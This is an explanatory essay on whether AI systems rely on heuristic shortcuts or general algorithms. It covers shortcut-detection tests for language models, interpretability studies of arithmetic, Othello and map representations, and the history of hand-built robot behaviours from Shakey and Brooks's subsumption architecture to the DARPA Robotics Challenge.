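In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) examined a BERT score that seemed too good. BERT's best result in 20 training runs was 77%, while people without training averaged 80%. In the task, a system reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two further statements makes the reason support the claim. For example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The system should choose the statement that other search engines do not redirect to Google over the statement that they all do.

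Many of the correct statements contained "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two statements contained it, and choosing that statement was right 61% of the time. BERT also reached 71% accuracy in its best run when it saw only the two statements, without the accompanying claim or reason.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim reversed. In one item, the reversed claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the right choice becomes the statement that all other search engines redirect to it. As with the two sentences of a Winograd schema, a rule that ignores the change gets one version right and the other wrong. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

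They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about comprehending arguments. This is a fair conclusion about BERT after training on the 1,210 examples in that dataset, but it doesn't show that the network had no relevant knowledge. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, found that BERT did use relevant knowledge on commonsense questions, and that having more of this knowledge was associated with higher accuracy.

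### Comparisons that contradict a model's own figures

McCoy and colleagues counted every cue and counterexample in MultiNLI, but current language models are trained on too much text for that. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, compared models' answers with figures the models gave separately. They asked a model whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked it for the length of each. If the model gives a greater length for the Nile but answers "the Danube", the mistake doesn't come from missing knowledge. The study covered ten quantities, including the heights of buildings and the heat of peppers, and ten models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families.

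On average, the models' figures put the pairs in the right order considerably more often than their direct answers did. The smallest models' direct answers were barely better than chance.

Lehmann and colleagues examined three cues in questions that compare two items: which item the question mentioned first, which was more famous, as measured by page views, and which name was more closely associated with words like "longest". These cues often agree with the truth. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is tall. They therefore selected questions so that each cue agreed with the truth half the time, independently of the others. Order had the largest effect. The smallest Qwen3 model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to choose. Fame raised the chance of a right answer by roughly 10% to 25%, and word association by 5% to 15%.

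A simple statistical formula that used only these cues predicted the smallest models' answers better than the models' own numerical estimates did. For larger models, the estimates predicted the answers better. The 32-billion-parameter models also tended to follow their estimates when these were accurate and far apart, and to follow the cues when the estimates were unreliable. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not switch in this way, which explains why Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B did worse at comparing than some much larger models despite giving more accurate estimates. Relying on fame is reasonable when a model's estimates are poor, so the larger models improved partly by using the shortcut at better times.

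Lehmann and colleagues had the Qwen3 models reason step by step, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Accuracy and agreement with the models' own figures each rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. A model that looked up two numbers and compared them would give answers that match its own figures nearly every time. In many of the written-out steps, a Qwen3 model chose an answer first and then produced numbers to support it. A length limit also cut off some answers, so longer reasoning might have helped more. The study did not include the largest commercial models.

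### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, but here the unstated need to bring the car overrides it.

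Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that the answer "drive" is also ambiguous. A model may have taken the car into account, or it may tend to recommend the more cautious option in any question of this type. To separate these explanations, they asked each question in two versions, one with the condition and one without. In a version without it, for example, someone goes to the car wash only to buy a gift card and can walk.

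Li and colleagues first varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, favoured "walk" for a trip to the car wash and, as a comparison, to a coffee shop. The preference for walking to the car wash faded with distance in much the same way as it did for coffee, and was lower by a roughly constant amount. If the need for the car had settled the matter, the preference for driving would have been the same at every distance. Six of the models favoured walking at short range. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving, but it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to change its choice. The experiment measured the preference for an immediate answer, so it doesn't show what the models would do after reasoning.

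Their main test, CORE-100, allowed for that. In each of its 100 minimal pairs, a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden condition and reverses the answer people prefer. Ten models answered each version seven times, with their usual reasoning settings. Selectivity is how often a model takes the condition into account when it applies, minus how often it answers as if the condition applied when it doesn't. A model that always makes the cautious choice scores 1 − 1 = 0.

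| Model | Cautious choice, condition applies | Cautious choice, condition removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
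| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first on an ordinary test, which includes only questions where the condition applies. It ranks fourth here because it also made the cautious choice in 18% of its answers when there was no reason to. Every model made this error more often than it missed a real condition.

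The original failure also persisted. When something had to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash, the models accounted for this only 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of condition. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive in only 46% of answers on average.

Li and colleagues asked four models to reason step by step, which had almost no effect, changing selectivity by between −0.013 and +0.009. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt in their main analysis produced a statistically reliable gain, which was 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when it was told to break the goal into steps. Another prompt, which asked for a list of necessary conditions, had seemed to improve GPT-5.4 by 9 percentage points on a looser set of questions, but it lowered the model's selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04.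 These results concern added instructions and do not show that reasoning is useless here, since R1, which came second, reasons at length before it answers even without such instructions.

Newer models did not consistently do better. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than the human raters, while GPT-5.4 did worse than the older and much smaller Qwen3-32B. The study tested the commercial models as they were in July 2026, and it measured only the models' answers, not the computations that produced them.

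### Arithmetic with changed numbers

Mathematics problems suit this kind of test well because an examiner can change the numbers or the wording and still know the right answer. Two such tests, GSM-Symbolic and MATH-Perturb, modify familiar problems. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that a model can have a high average score and still use fragile methods.

SenseMath, a test by Zhuang and colleagues, keeps the wording of a problem and changes the numbers so that a quick method works or stops working. To multiply 98 by 14, for instance, one can take 100 × 14 and subtract 2 × 14, but no such trick helps with 73 × 14. The quick method is valid for 98, so it becomes a heuristic hack only if a system uses something like it where the numbers don't allow it. The test has 4,800 problems with numbers of 2 to 16 digits. Zhuang and colleagues gave them to Llama-3.1-8B,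 two Qwen3 models (with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters) and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

When asked simply to work step by step, the models used a quick method in fewer than 40% of their answers to four-digit problems that suited one. A prompt that encouraged mathematical intuition and easy calculations improved the more capable models on these problems, by up to 15% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the two models with 8 billion parameters gained nothing or got worse. On problems where no quick method applied, the same prompt reduced accuracy by up to 12%, because models estimated instead of calculating. When asked whether a problem had a quick solution, the models answered yes for nearly every one. Only between 2% and 24% of their attempts to write a new problem that a given trick would solve were valid.

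Here, working step by step did protect against the hack, since the losses appeared when the prompt steered models away from working that way. GPT-4.1-mini, the successor to GPT-4o-mini, also scored almost perfectly on four-digit problems when it worked step by step. All five models were small or came from 2025 or earlier, so their misjudgements may not be typical of the strongest models of 2026.

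### People on the same items

People also rely on rules of thumb, so a shortcut alone does not prove that a model lacks intelligence. Geirhos and colleagues describe a shortcut used by rats, which found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. They had seemed to be telling apart subtle shades of colour, although rats see colour poorly. On a multiple-choice exam, students who memorise a book can likewise outscore those who understand it. It is therefore more informative to ask whether people and models make the same mistakes on the same items.

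People also fail on some of the sentence patterns in HANS, but their overall pattern of errors differs from BERT's. In an earlier experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS items to 95 online workers, who got 76% right, and to three linguists, who got 97%. The workers scored 75% when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 77% when it did not, so their errors did not favour the answer that the overlap rule gives, whereas almost all of BERT's did. The workers had passed a few very easy control questions that another 105 people failed, so they were more attentive than the average recruit.

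On CORE-100, the best models came close to the human raters. Li and colleagues kept only the pairs on which most raters agreed, which slightly inflated the human results. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the raters. Llama 4 Scout was less than half as selective.

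## Heuristics and algorithms inside language models

Tests such as HANS and CORE-100 record only a model's answers, so a high score could come from either a general algorithm or a large enough set of shortcuts. Errors don't rule out a general algorithm, since a model may carry one out imprecisely, much as people who know how to add still make mistakes in long sums.

Asking a model how it reached an answer is not much help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that talking to a model has limits, as people don't know all the details of how their own brains work either. Its researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by a method quite different from the one taught in school. When they asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens.

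### How researchers look inside

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. It represents each token as a long list of values, called activations, and passes these through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between tokens, and simple units called neurons process the information at each token. Finally, the model computes a score for every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

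Researchers use activation patching to find which components of a model matter for a task. Suppose a model completes "226 − 68 =" with 158. A researcher runs it on a different problem, "21 + 17 =", and saves the activations. She runs the subtraction again, replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If 158 becomes less likely or 38 more likely, the component contributes to the calculation. In a related method, ablation, she sets the component's activation to zero or to its average value and checks what the model can no longer do.

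These interventions matter because a component can respond to something without affecting the answer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact from the activations, but this shows only that the activations contain the information. The best evidence comes from predicting which answers an intervention will change, and then carrying it out.

### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

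Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used these methods on Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Each problem was an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, each small enough to be a single token.

In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the end of the problem, where neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues kept only the components they had identified and set the rest to their average values, the model retained 96% of its original performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough.

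Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, when a number fell within some range, or when the numbers left a particular remainder after division. The problem 226 − 68 matches several of these patterns. Each matching neuron adds a little to the score of 158, directly or through later layers, until 158 has the highest score. This is a bag of heuristics because each rule is narrow and the answer comes from their combined effect.

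Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these. As expected, switching off one type mainly harmed the problems that matched it. Accuracy on those problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on the others fell by less. The loss was only partial because each problem also matched other types. In another test, they used a problem's numbers and correct answer to predict which neurons the model would need to solve it. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from types that did not match the problem.

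In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. The errors therefore seem to come from rules that are too weak or do not respond when they should, rather than from missing rules.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved versions of Pythia from different stages of training. The heuristics developed gradually and were already the main source of correct answers in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. The team found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

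Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two main limitations. They defined the types from patterns that people could recognise, so they may have missed other kinds of organisation. The models they studied also process each number as a single token, whereas the school method needs separate digits, so a model that processes digits one by one might work differently.

### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku affect one another, including when the model calculates 36 + 59. A feature is a pattern of activation that stands for something, such as a number near 60. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a philosophical review of such research, several paths work on this calculation at the same time. One estimates the answer at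 about 92, another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5, and a further path gives 95 as the last two digits.

Together, the rough estimate and the last digit are enough to find the answer. Suppose the estimate is 92, the true answer is between 88 and 96, and its last digit is 5. The answer must then be 95. The estimate alone would be wrong by three, and the last digit wouldn't rule out 85 or 105.

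The last-digit rule is exact, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers added. The estimate has to be less than 5 away from the true sum. If it always is, the two paths together get every sum right and form a general algorithm, although not the one taught in schools. If the estimate is sometimes further off, they are a heuristic hack that fails on those sums. Finding separate rules inside a model therefore doesn't show that it lacks a general algorithm. Whether it has one also depends on how accurate the rules are and how they combine.

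### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more organisation. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had also examined the first two models.

They found that the models represent a number roughly as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with four circles. The position on the line grows with the number. On a circle of period T, the number a is at an angle of 360° × a/T, so 7, 17 and 27 all have the same position on the circle of period 10. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles and dropping any full turns, as when a clock hand moves past 12. For 36 + 59, this gives:

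| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Ends in 95 |

The line separates 95 from 195. The circle of period 100 makes the other circles unnecessary in principle, but a small error on it would change the answer, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the circle of period 10.

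To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then patched in the activations for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by up to 8.3. Patching in only the helix's approximation of those activations raised it by up to 7.2, compared with 3.1 for a polynomial curve. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. GPT-J's middle layers combined the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, which later layers converted into an answer.

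Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices, though they suspect that the models use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They also allow that the clock method may be only one of several that a model uses, partly because the sum's helix had less influence in Llama. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right and Llama 98%, so if the models follow this procedure, they follow it imprecisely. The helix also explained multiplication and division less well.

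The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues call a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as reading the circle of period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a role in addition but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. The two groups disagree mainly about whether the neurons are an unordered collection or carry out the steps of a procedure. Finding out how the helices combine would do much to settle this.

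### From memorising to a general rule

The process is easier to follow in a very small network. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer network on modular addition, where numbers wrap around after reaching a limit. With a limit of 113, for example, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The researchers trained the network on some of the sums, without giving it the rule, and tested it on the rest.

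The network soon memorised every training example but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. The network had replaced its memorised answers, which were like Levesque's giant table, with a general method more like his pamphlet.

The new method also used circles. With 113 positions on a circle, adding the angles for 55 and 71 leads to position 13 without a separate step for wrapping around. One circle gives 12 and 14 almost as high a score as 13, so the network used five, each with a different spacing between consecutive numbers, and only the right answer gets a high score on all five.

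In these experiments, grokking depended on weight decay, a penalty for large weights that works against storing many separate answers. Switching off parts of the network at different stages showed that the general method had formed before test accuracy jumped. Accuracy rose only as the penalty removed the memorised answers. A network can therefore make progress while its test score stays flat, so scores alone may not be enough to identify a plateau.

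The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a general algorithm, but not that it usually does so in large models, which have to learn a vast number of tasks at once and have far more room to memorise. The task's full addition table has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

### Comparing quantities with units

A language model could judge whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m by converting both lengths to the same unit and comparing them. It could also use a cruder method, weighing the larger number in 110 cm against the larger unit in 1.2 m. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda et al., 2026) examines which method better describes seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

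They measured how close a comparison is with a margin, which in logarithms to base 10 is

(log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04.

The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units (a centimetre is 0.01 metres). The result is negative, so 1.2 m is longer, but the two parts almost cancel. The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero.

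Imprecise conversion would also cause errors when the difference between two quantities is near zero. Sasaki and colleagues therefore fitted formulas to predict how strongly a model preferred each answer. When the smallest Qwen3 model compared metric lengths, the exact margin explained 69% of the variation in preference. A formula that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 82%. On close comparisons, the exact margin explained 2% and the simpler formula explained 76%. These errors are too systematic to be random mistakes in an otherwise correct conversion.

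Sasaki and colleagues also changed activations to see whether these cues affected the answers. They located the parts of the activations that represented the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and replaced them with parts taken from other comparisons. The model's answers changed as predicted more often than when they replaced the parts that represented the converted lengths. However, the predictions were based on the exact sum of the two differences, so a model that added them correctly would also pass the test. The experiment supports the claim that models represent the two differences, but the evidence that they use them crudely comes mainly from the formulas.

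Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a cue that predicts the model's answer "without fully implementing the correct comparison rule". Formally, a rule is a heuristic if it gives the wrong answer for at least one pair of quantities, so even a rule that failed on one pair in a billion would qualify. They also caution that their methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism a model uses. Their account is a simplified description that fits the behaviour better than the alternatives they tested.

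The findings apply to models that answer immediately. In the examples Sasaki and colleagues looked at, a version of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing often converted the units explicitly, though on easy comparisons it sometimes just wrote that one quantity was clearly larger.

### Boards and maps

Some tasks require a model to track a changing situation. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show what is on the board.

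Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games, without the rules or any picture of a board. Beckmann and Queloz report that it almost always produced legal moves, even in games it could not have memorised. The researchers checked this by removing every game with a certain opening, about a quarter of all possible games, from the training data and testing the model on those.

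Probes could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. These probes were fairly complex, so they might have been computing the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues then found that very simple probes also worked if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The interventions are even more convincing, because when researchers changed a disc in the model's internal board, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one.

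Even so, Othello-GPT also relies on heuristics. Later researchers found neurons with local rules, such as updating particular squares when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other neurons tracked the stage of the game and favoured moves common at that point. Near the end of a game, the model seemed to rely less on its internal board, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough. A model can therefore have an accurate representation of the board that it builds partly from narrow rules and doesn't always use.

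A model's representation can also be much worse than its predictions suggest. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always predicted a legal next turn. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some running in impossible directions or passing over other streets.

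Vafa and colleagues tested whether models had a coherent map. A model with such a map should accept the same continuations after two routes that end at the same junction, because the same onward journeys are possible from both, and should distinguish routes that end at different junctions. The models often failed these tests, and as a result they often could not find a valid way to the destination when the researchers occasionally forced them to make a different legal turn from the one they had chosen. For a model trained on shortest routes, forcing about one turn in a hundred reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to about two thirds. Models trained on random journeys did better, probably because their training included streets that are not on efficient routes.

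The contrast with Othello-GPT shows why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence either way. A model can easily predict legal turns without tracking the exact location, since many junctions allow the same turns. A detour is a distribution shift that makes the exact location matter.

### Shortcuts that give the right answer

Some shortcuts give exact answers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Bingbin Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies systems with a limited number of states, in which the current state and the next input determine the new state. A light switch, for example, has the states "on" and "off" and the inputs "press" and "leave alone". The obvious way to find the final state is to follow the inputs one by one. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, handles all the inputs in parallel and has a fixed number of layers, too few to follow a thousand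 inputs in this way.

It doesn't have to. For the light switch, it can count the presses and check whether the total is odd. More generally, each input is a rule that assigns a new state to every old one, and two successive rules can be merged into one. A network can merge neighbouring rules in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, until one rule is left. With 1,024 inputs, this takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Liu and colleagues proved that a number of layers proportional to log T is enough for any such process with T inputs. For a large class of processes, the number of layers needn't grow with T.

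These methods skip steps but give the right answer for every sequence up to the length they were built for, so they are not heuristic hacks. But the mathematical result concerns what a network can compute, and a trained network may learn a less reliable method. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, shallow networks learned many of these processes almost perfectly, but what they learned often failed on sequences that were longer or had a different mix of inputs. A network that counts presses may never have learned to handle totals outside its training range.

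### Mixed mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single language model uses a "motley mix" of general mechanisms and heuristics, often on the same problem, so the question of which kind models use is badly posed. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for instance, words such as "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, whoever is named, while a separate path from the name favours basketball.

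They also cite an experiment that separated the two kinds of mechanism across a whole model. The researchers estimated how much small changes to the weights affected the model's performance, averaged over many inputs. Weights that many tasks share have a large average effect, while weights that store a particular text have a small one because they matter only when that text comes up. Removing the weights with small effects made the model worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning largely intact.

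A language model can have a general mechanism for a task without that mechanism determining its answer. In one set of studies, researchers found a circuit that correctly handled the logical form of syllogisms, arguments such as "All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits". The models were less likely to accept an equally valid argument with absurd premises, because mechanisms that respond to content overrode the logical one. The car-wash failures might have a similar cause.

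Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success is a poor reason to trust a model, because that success might come from many shallow heuristics. They grant that people use shortcuts too, but think people are distinctive because they can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. Their evidence that models mix heuristics and algorithms is stronger than their evidence for this contrast with people, since the studies of arithmetic and Othello did not test whether models can override a heuristic by reasoning in writing.

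The number of mechanisms is also a poor guide to reliability. The modular addition network combined five circles, none of which was precise enough alone, and was almost never wrong. The syllogism circuit was sound, but the model still made mistakes because other mechanisms outweighed it.

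## Hand-built behaviours in robots

ELIZA's users made up for much of what the program lacked. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people do this for many AI programs, but that robots get no such help from the physical world. If a robot misjudges where a wall is, it hits the wall. Even so, programmers long wrote most robot behaviours by hand, and they disagreed about whether a robot also needs a model of the world.

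### Shakey's model of its rooms

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at SRI, an institute in California, developed a wheeled robot called Shakey. It carried a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors, and a large computer controlled it by radio. Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984) collects the main parts of the project's technical reports.

In each cycle, Shakey's vision programs turned camera pictures into statements about the rooms, a planner used the statements to find a series of actions, and another program carried out the actions and checked the results. The statements were in formal logic and recorded facts such as which room each box was in and which doorways were clear. One set of experiments started with 170 statements.

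In one of these experiments, the robot was told to block a doorway with a certain box. Its planner, STRIPS, had a description of each action, listing the conditions it required and the statements it would make true or false. STRIPS searched for an action that would make "the doorway is blocked" true and found that pushing a box in front of it would. For that, the robot had to be in the same room as the box. It wasn't, so STRIPS searched for an action that would take it there, and so on. The finished plan had five steps: go to a door, go through it, go to a second door, go through that, and push the box.

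The experimenters also planned to block the second door with a box that was missing from Shakey's model. A vision program would notice the box, work out its size and position, and add it to the model. Shakey would then take a different route through another room. STRIPS would not have to make a new plan, because it stored plans in a general form, with blanks for the rooms and doors. The report describes what the team expected to happen, so it explains the design but doesn't show how reliable the design was.

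Shakey was very slow. Its programs had to update the model as the robot moved and search it whenever they made a plan. Each movement also made the robot's position less certain, and when the uncertainty grew too large, Shakey had to photograph a landmark such as a door frame to correct its estimate of where it was. Analysing an unfamiliar scene took a relatively long time.

It also needed specially prepared rooms. The team built plain boxes and wedges and painted them red, grey or white. They had first used black, but it reflected too little light for the range finder. They chose floor tiles without visible markings and spaced the lights evenly to eliminate most shadows. The model allowed for unknown objects in only one room, and the experimenters put the extra box there.

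Shakey's reasoning also depended on hand-built routines, because its plans were sequences of preprogrammed actions (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972). Its vision programs included hand-written tricks too. Richard Duda, who described them in one of the reports, wrote that general methods were slow, while special-purpose methods were fast but could fail badly if their assumptions, which were usually unstated, did not hold. He expected that a robot would eventually need both.

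### Brooks's layers

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers still thought a mobile robot should have separate systems for sensing, planning and execution. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed dividing the work by behaviour instead. The bottom layer made the robot avoid objects, the next made it wander, and a third made it explore. Each layer linked sensors to motors. A higher layer could override a lower one by replacing its messages, but the lower layers kept running. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture. The layers consisted of small modules that exchanged simple messages, with no shared memory or central controller.

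In the bottom layer, twelve sonar sensors measured the distances to nearby objects. One module treated each object as if it exerted a repulsive force on the robot, and added up the forces. Each force fell with the square of the distance, so an object half as far away pushed four times as hard. If the total was large, a module called Runaway made the robot retreat. Another module, Collide, stopped the robot if something was directly ahead.

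Suppose the robot is exploring and someone steps into its path. The explore layer has selected a distant point and keeps sending the direction to it, replacing the wander layer's random directions. A module called Avoid treats this goal as a force pulling the robot forward and adds it to the forces pushing the robot away from the person. The resulting direction leads past the person, and Avoid sends it to the motors in place of any command from Runaway. Collide still stops the robot if the person gets too close. The explore layer tracks how far the robot has actually moved, so it can still steer towards the original point after the detour. The robot never identifies the obstacle as a person or plans a route around it.

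The robot sometimes got stuck when a sonar error put the goal behind a wall, because the pull of the goal and the push of the wall could nearly cancel. Brooks had included a module that detected when the robot had been idle for a few seconds and made it look for a new corridor. This got the robot moving again, but towards a different destination rather than around the wall.

Brooks reported that the robot had run for some hours in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although he noted that the moving obstacles "have been careful to move slowly". Nobody had prepared the rooms for it. The explore layer was still unfinished, and it used sonar instead of the stereo vision Brooks had intended.

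### Why Brooks thought layers could lead to intelligence

Brooks meant these behaviours to be the first layers of an intelligent system, with later layers that would build maps, notice changes, reason about objects and make plans. He argued that complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment rather than a complex control system. Herbert Simon had made the same point about ants, whose paths wind more because of the ground than because of any deep thought. Brooks later said that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that keeps checking its sensors doesn't have to keep a detailed model up to date.

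He refused to build an artificial environment for his robots, because programmers who test a robot among simple painted blocks may come to rely on the simplicity of the blocks without noticing. Each layer had to work in ordinary rooms before he added the next. If a higher layer failed to produce a command in time, the robot would still behave sensibly, though its behaviour would be simpler.

Whether such a layer is a heuristic hack depends on its task. Moving away from whatever is near is nearly all that avoiding slow obstacles requires, and it works for objects the programmer never thought of, provided the sonar detects them. It is a much weaker way of deciding where to go, since two people could herd Brooks's robot through doorways just by walking up to it.

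### From insect-like robots to the Roomba

Brooks's group later built robots that behaved somewhat like insects. Herbert collected empty drinks cans in the offices of the MIT laboratory, using 15 simple behaviours and storing nothing for more than two seconds. Genghis walked over rough ground on six legs. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and writes that companies he helped found have put tens of millions of vacuuming robots into use. Early Roombas cleaned a floor without mapping it, by combining a few movements such as spiralling, following a wall and turning away after a bump. This is good enough for vacuuming because a missed patch matters little and the robot will probably cross it later.

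Game designers, and later roboticists, developed the behaviour tree, a related way of organising routines. The program runs through a branching list of conditions and actions many times a second, and can drop one action when a more urgent condition applies. A robot might check its battery before looking for the next object to pick up. As in Brooks's design, programmers have to write the behaviours and decide which take priority.

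The upper layers of Brooks's plan, which were meant to reason about objects and carry out plans to change the world, did not grow out of the lower ones in this way. In the 1990s, he and Lynn Andrea Stein built Cog, a humanoid robot intended to reach human-level intelligence. They hoped it would acquire common sense by interacting with people and things, but work on it had ended by 2003.

One explanation is that the approach left out something necessary. To block a doorway two rooms away, a robot needs some record of things it can't currently see. Shakey had such a record, but a robot that forgets everything after two seconds could not represent the task. Brooks's critics made a similar point about language and detailed maps. Another explanation is that the layers became too hard to coordinate as more were added. The sensors and computers of the time may also have been too poor to test the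 idea properly. Brooks thought sonar could not provide the rich descriptions that intelligent interaction would need.

The missing record is the best-supported of these explanations, because many later designs added one. Those designs had fast reactions at the bottom, a planner at the top, and a middle layer that chose between routines. But this evidence counts only against the version of the approach that had no lasting models. Brooks himself considered map-making crucial in 1986 and planned a layer for it.

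### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

By 2015, robots had far better sensors and computers, and a contest let outsiders see how well they worked. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) organised it to encourage people to develop robots for disasters such as the one at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. In the finals, held in Pomona, California, each robot had an hour for eight tasks: drive a vehicle, get out, open a door and go through it, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The robots carried their own power supply, and DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link to the operators.

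Only three of the 23 teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report. KAIST, a South Korean university, won with a robot that could walk or roll on wheels, finishing about six minutes ahead of the Florida institute IHMC. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that 19 teams scored points and ten earned more than half the available points. At the trials in December 2013, only three of 16 teams had earned more than half, although their robots had a constant link to the operators and drew power through a cable.

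The teams did better under harder conditions after only a year and a half, so these scores don't suggest a plateau. But Ackerman and Guizzo, in *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, note that the finals used smaller versions of most of the trial tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable. The scores also don't measure general ability, because the teams knew most of the tasks in advance and practised them on copies of the course.

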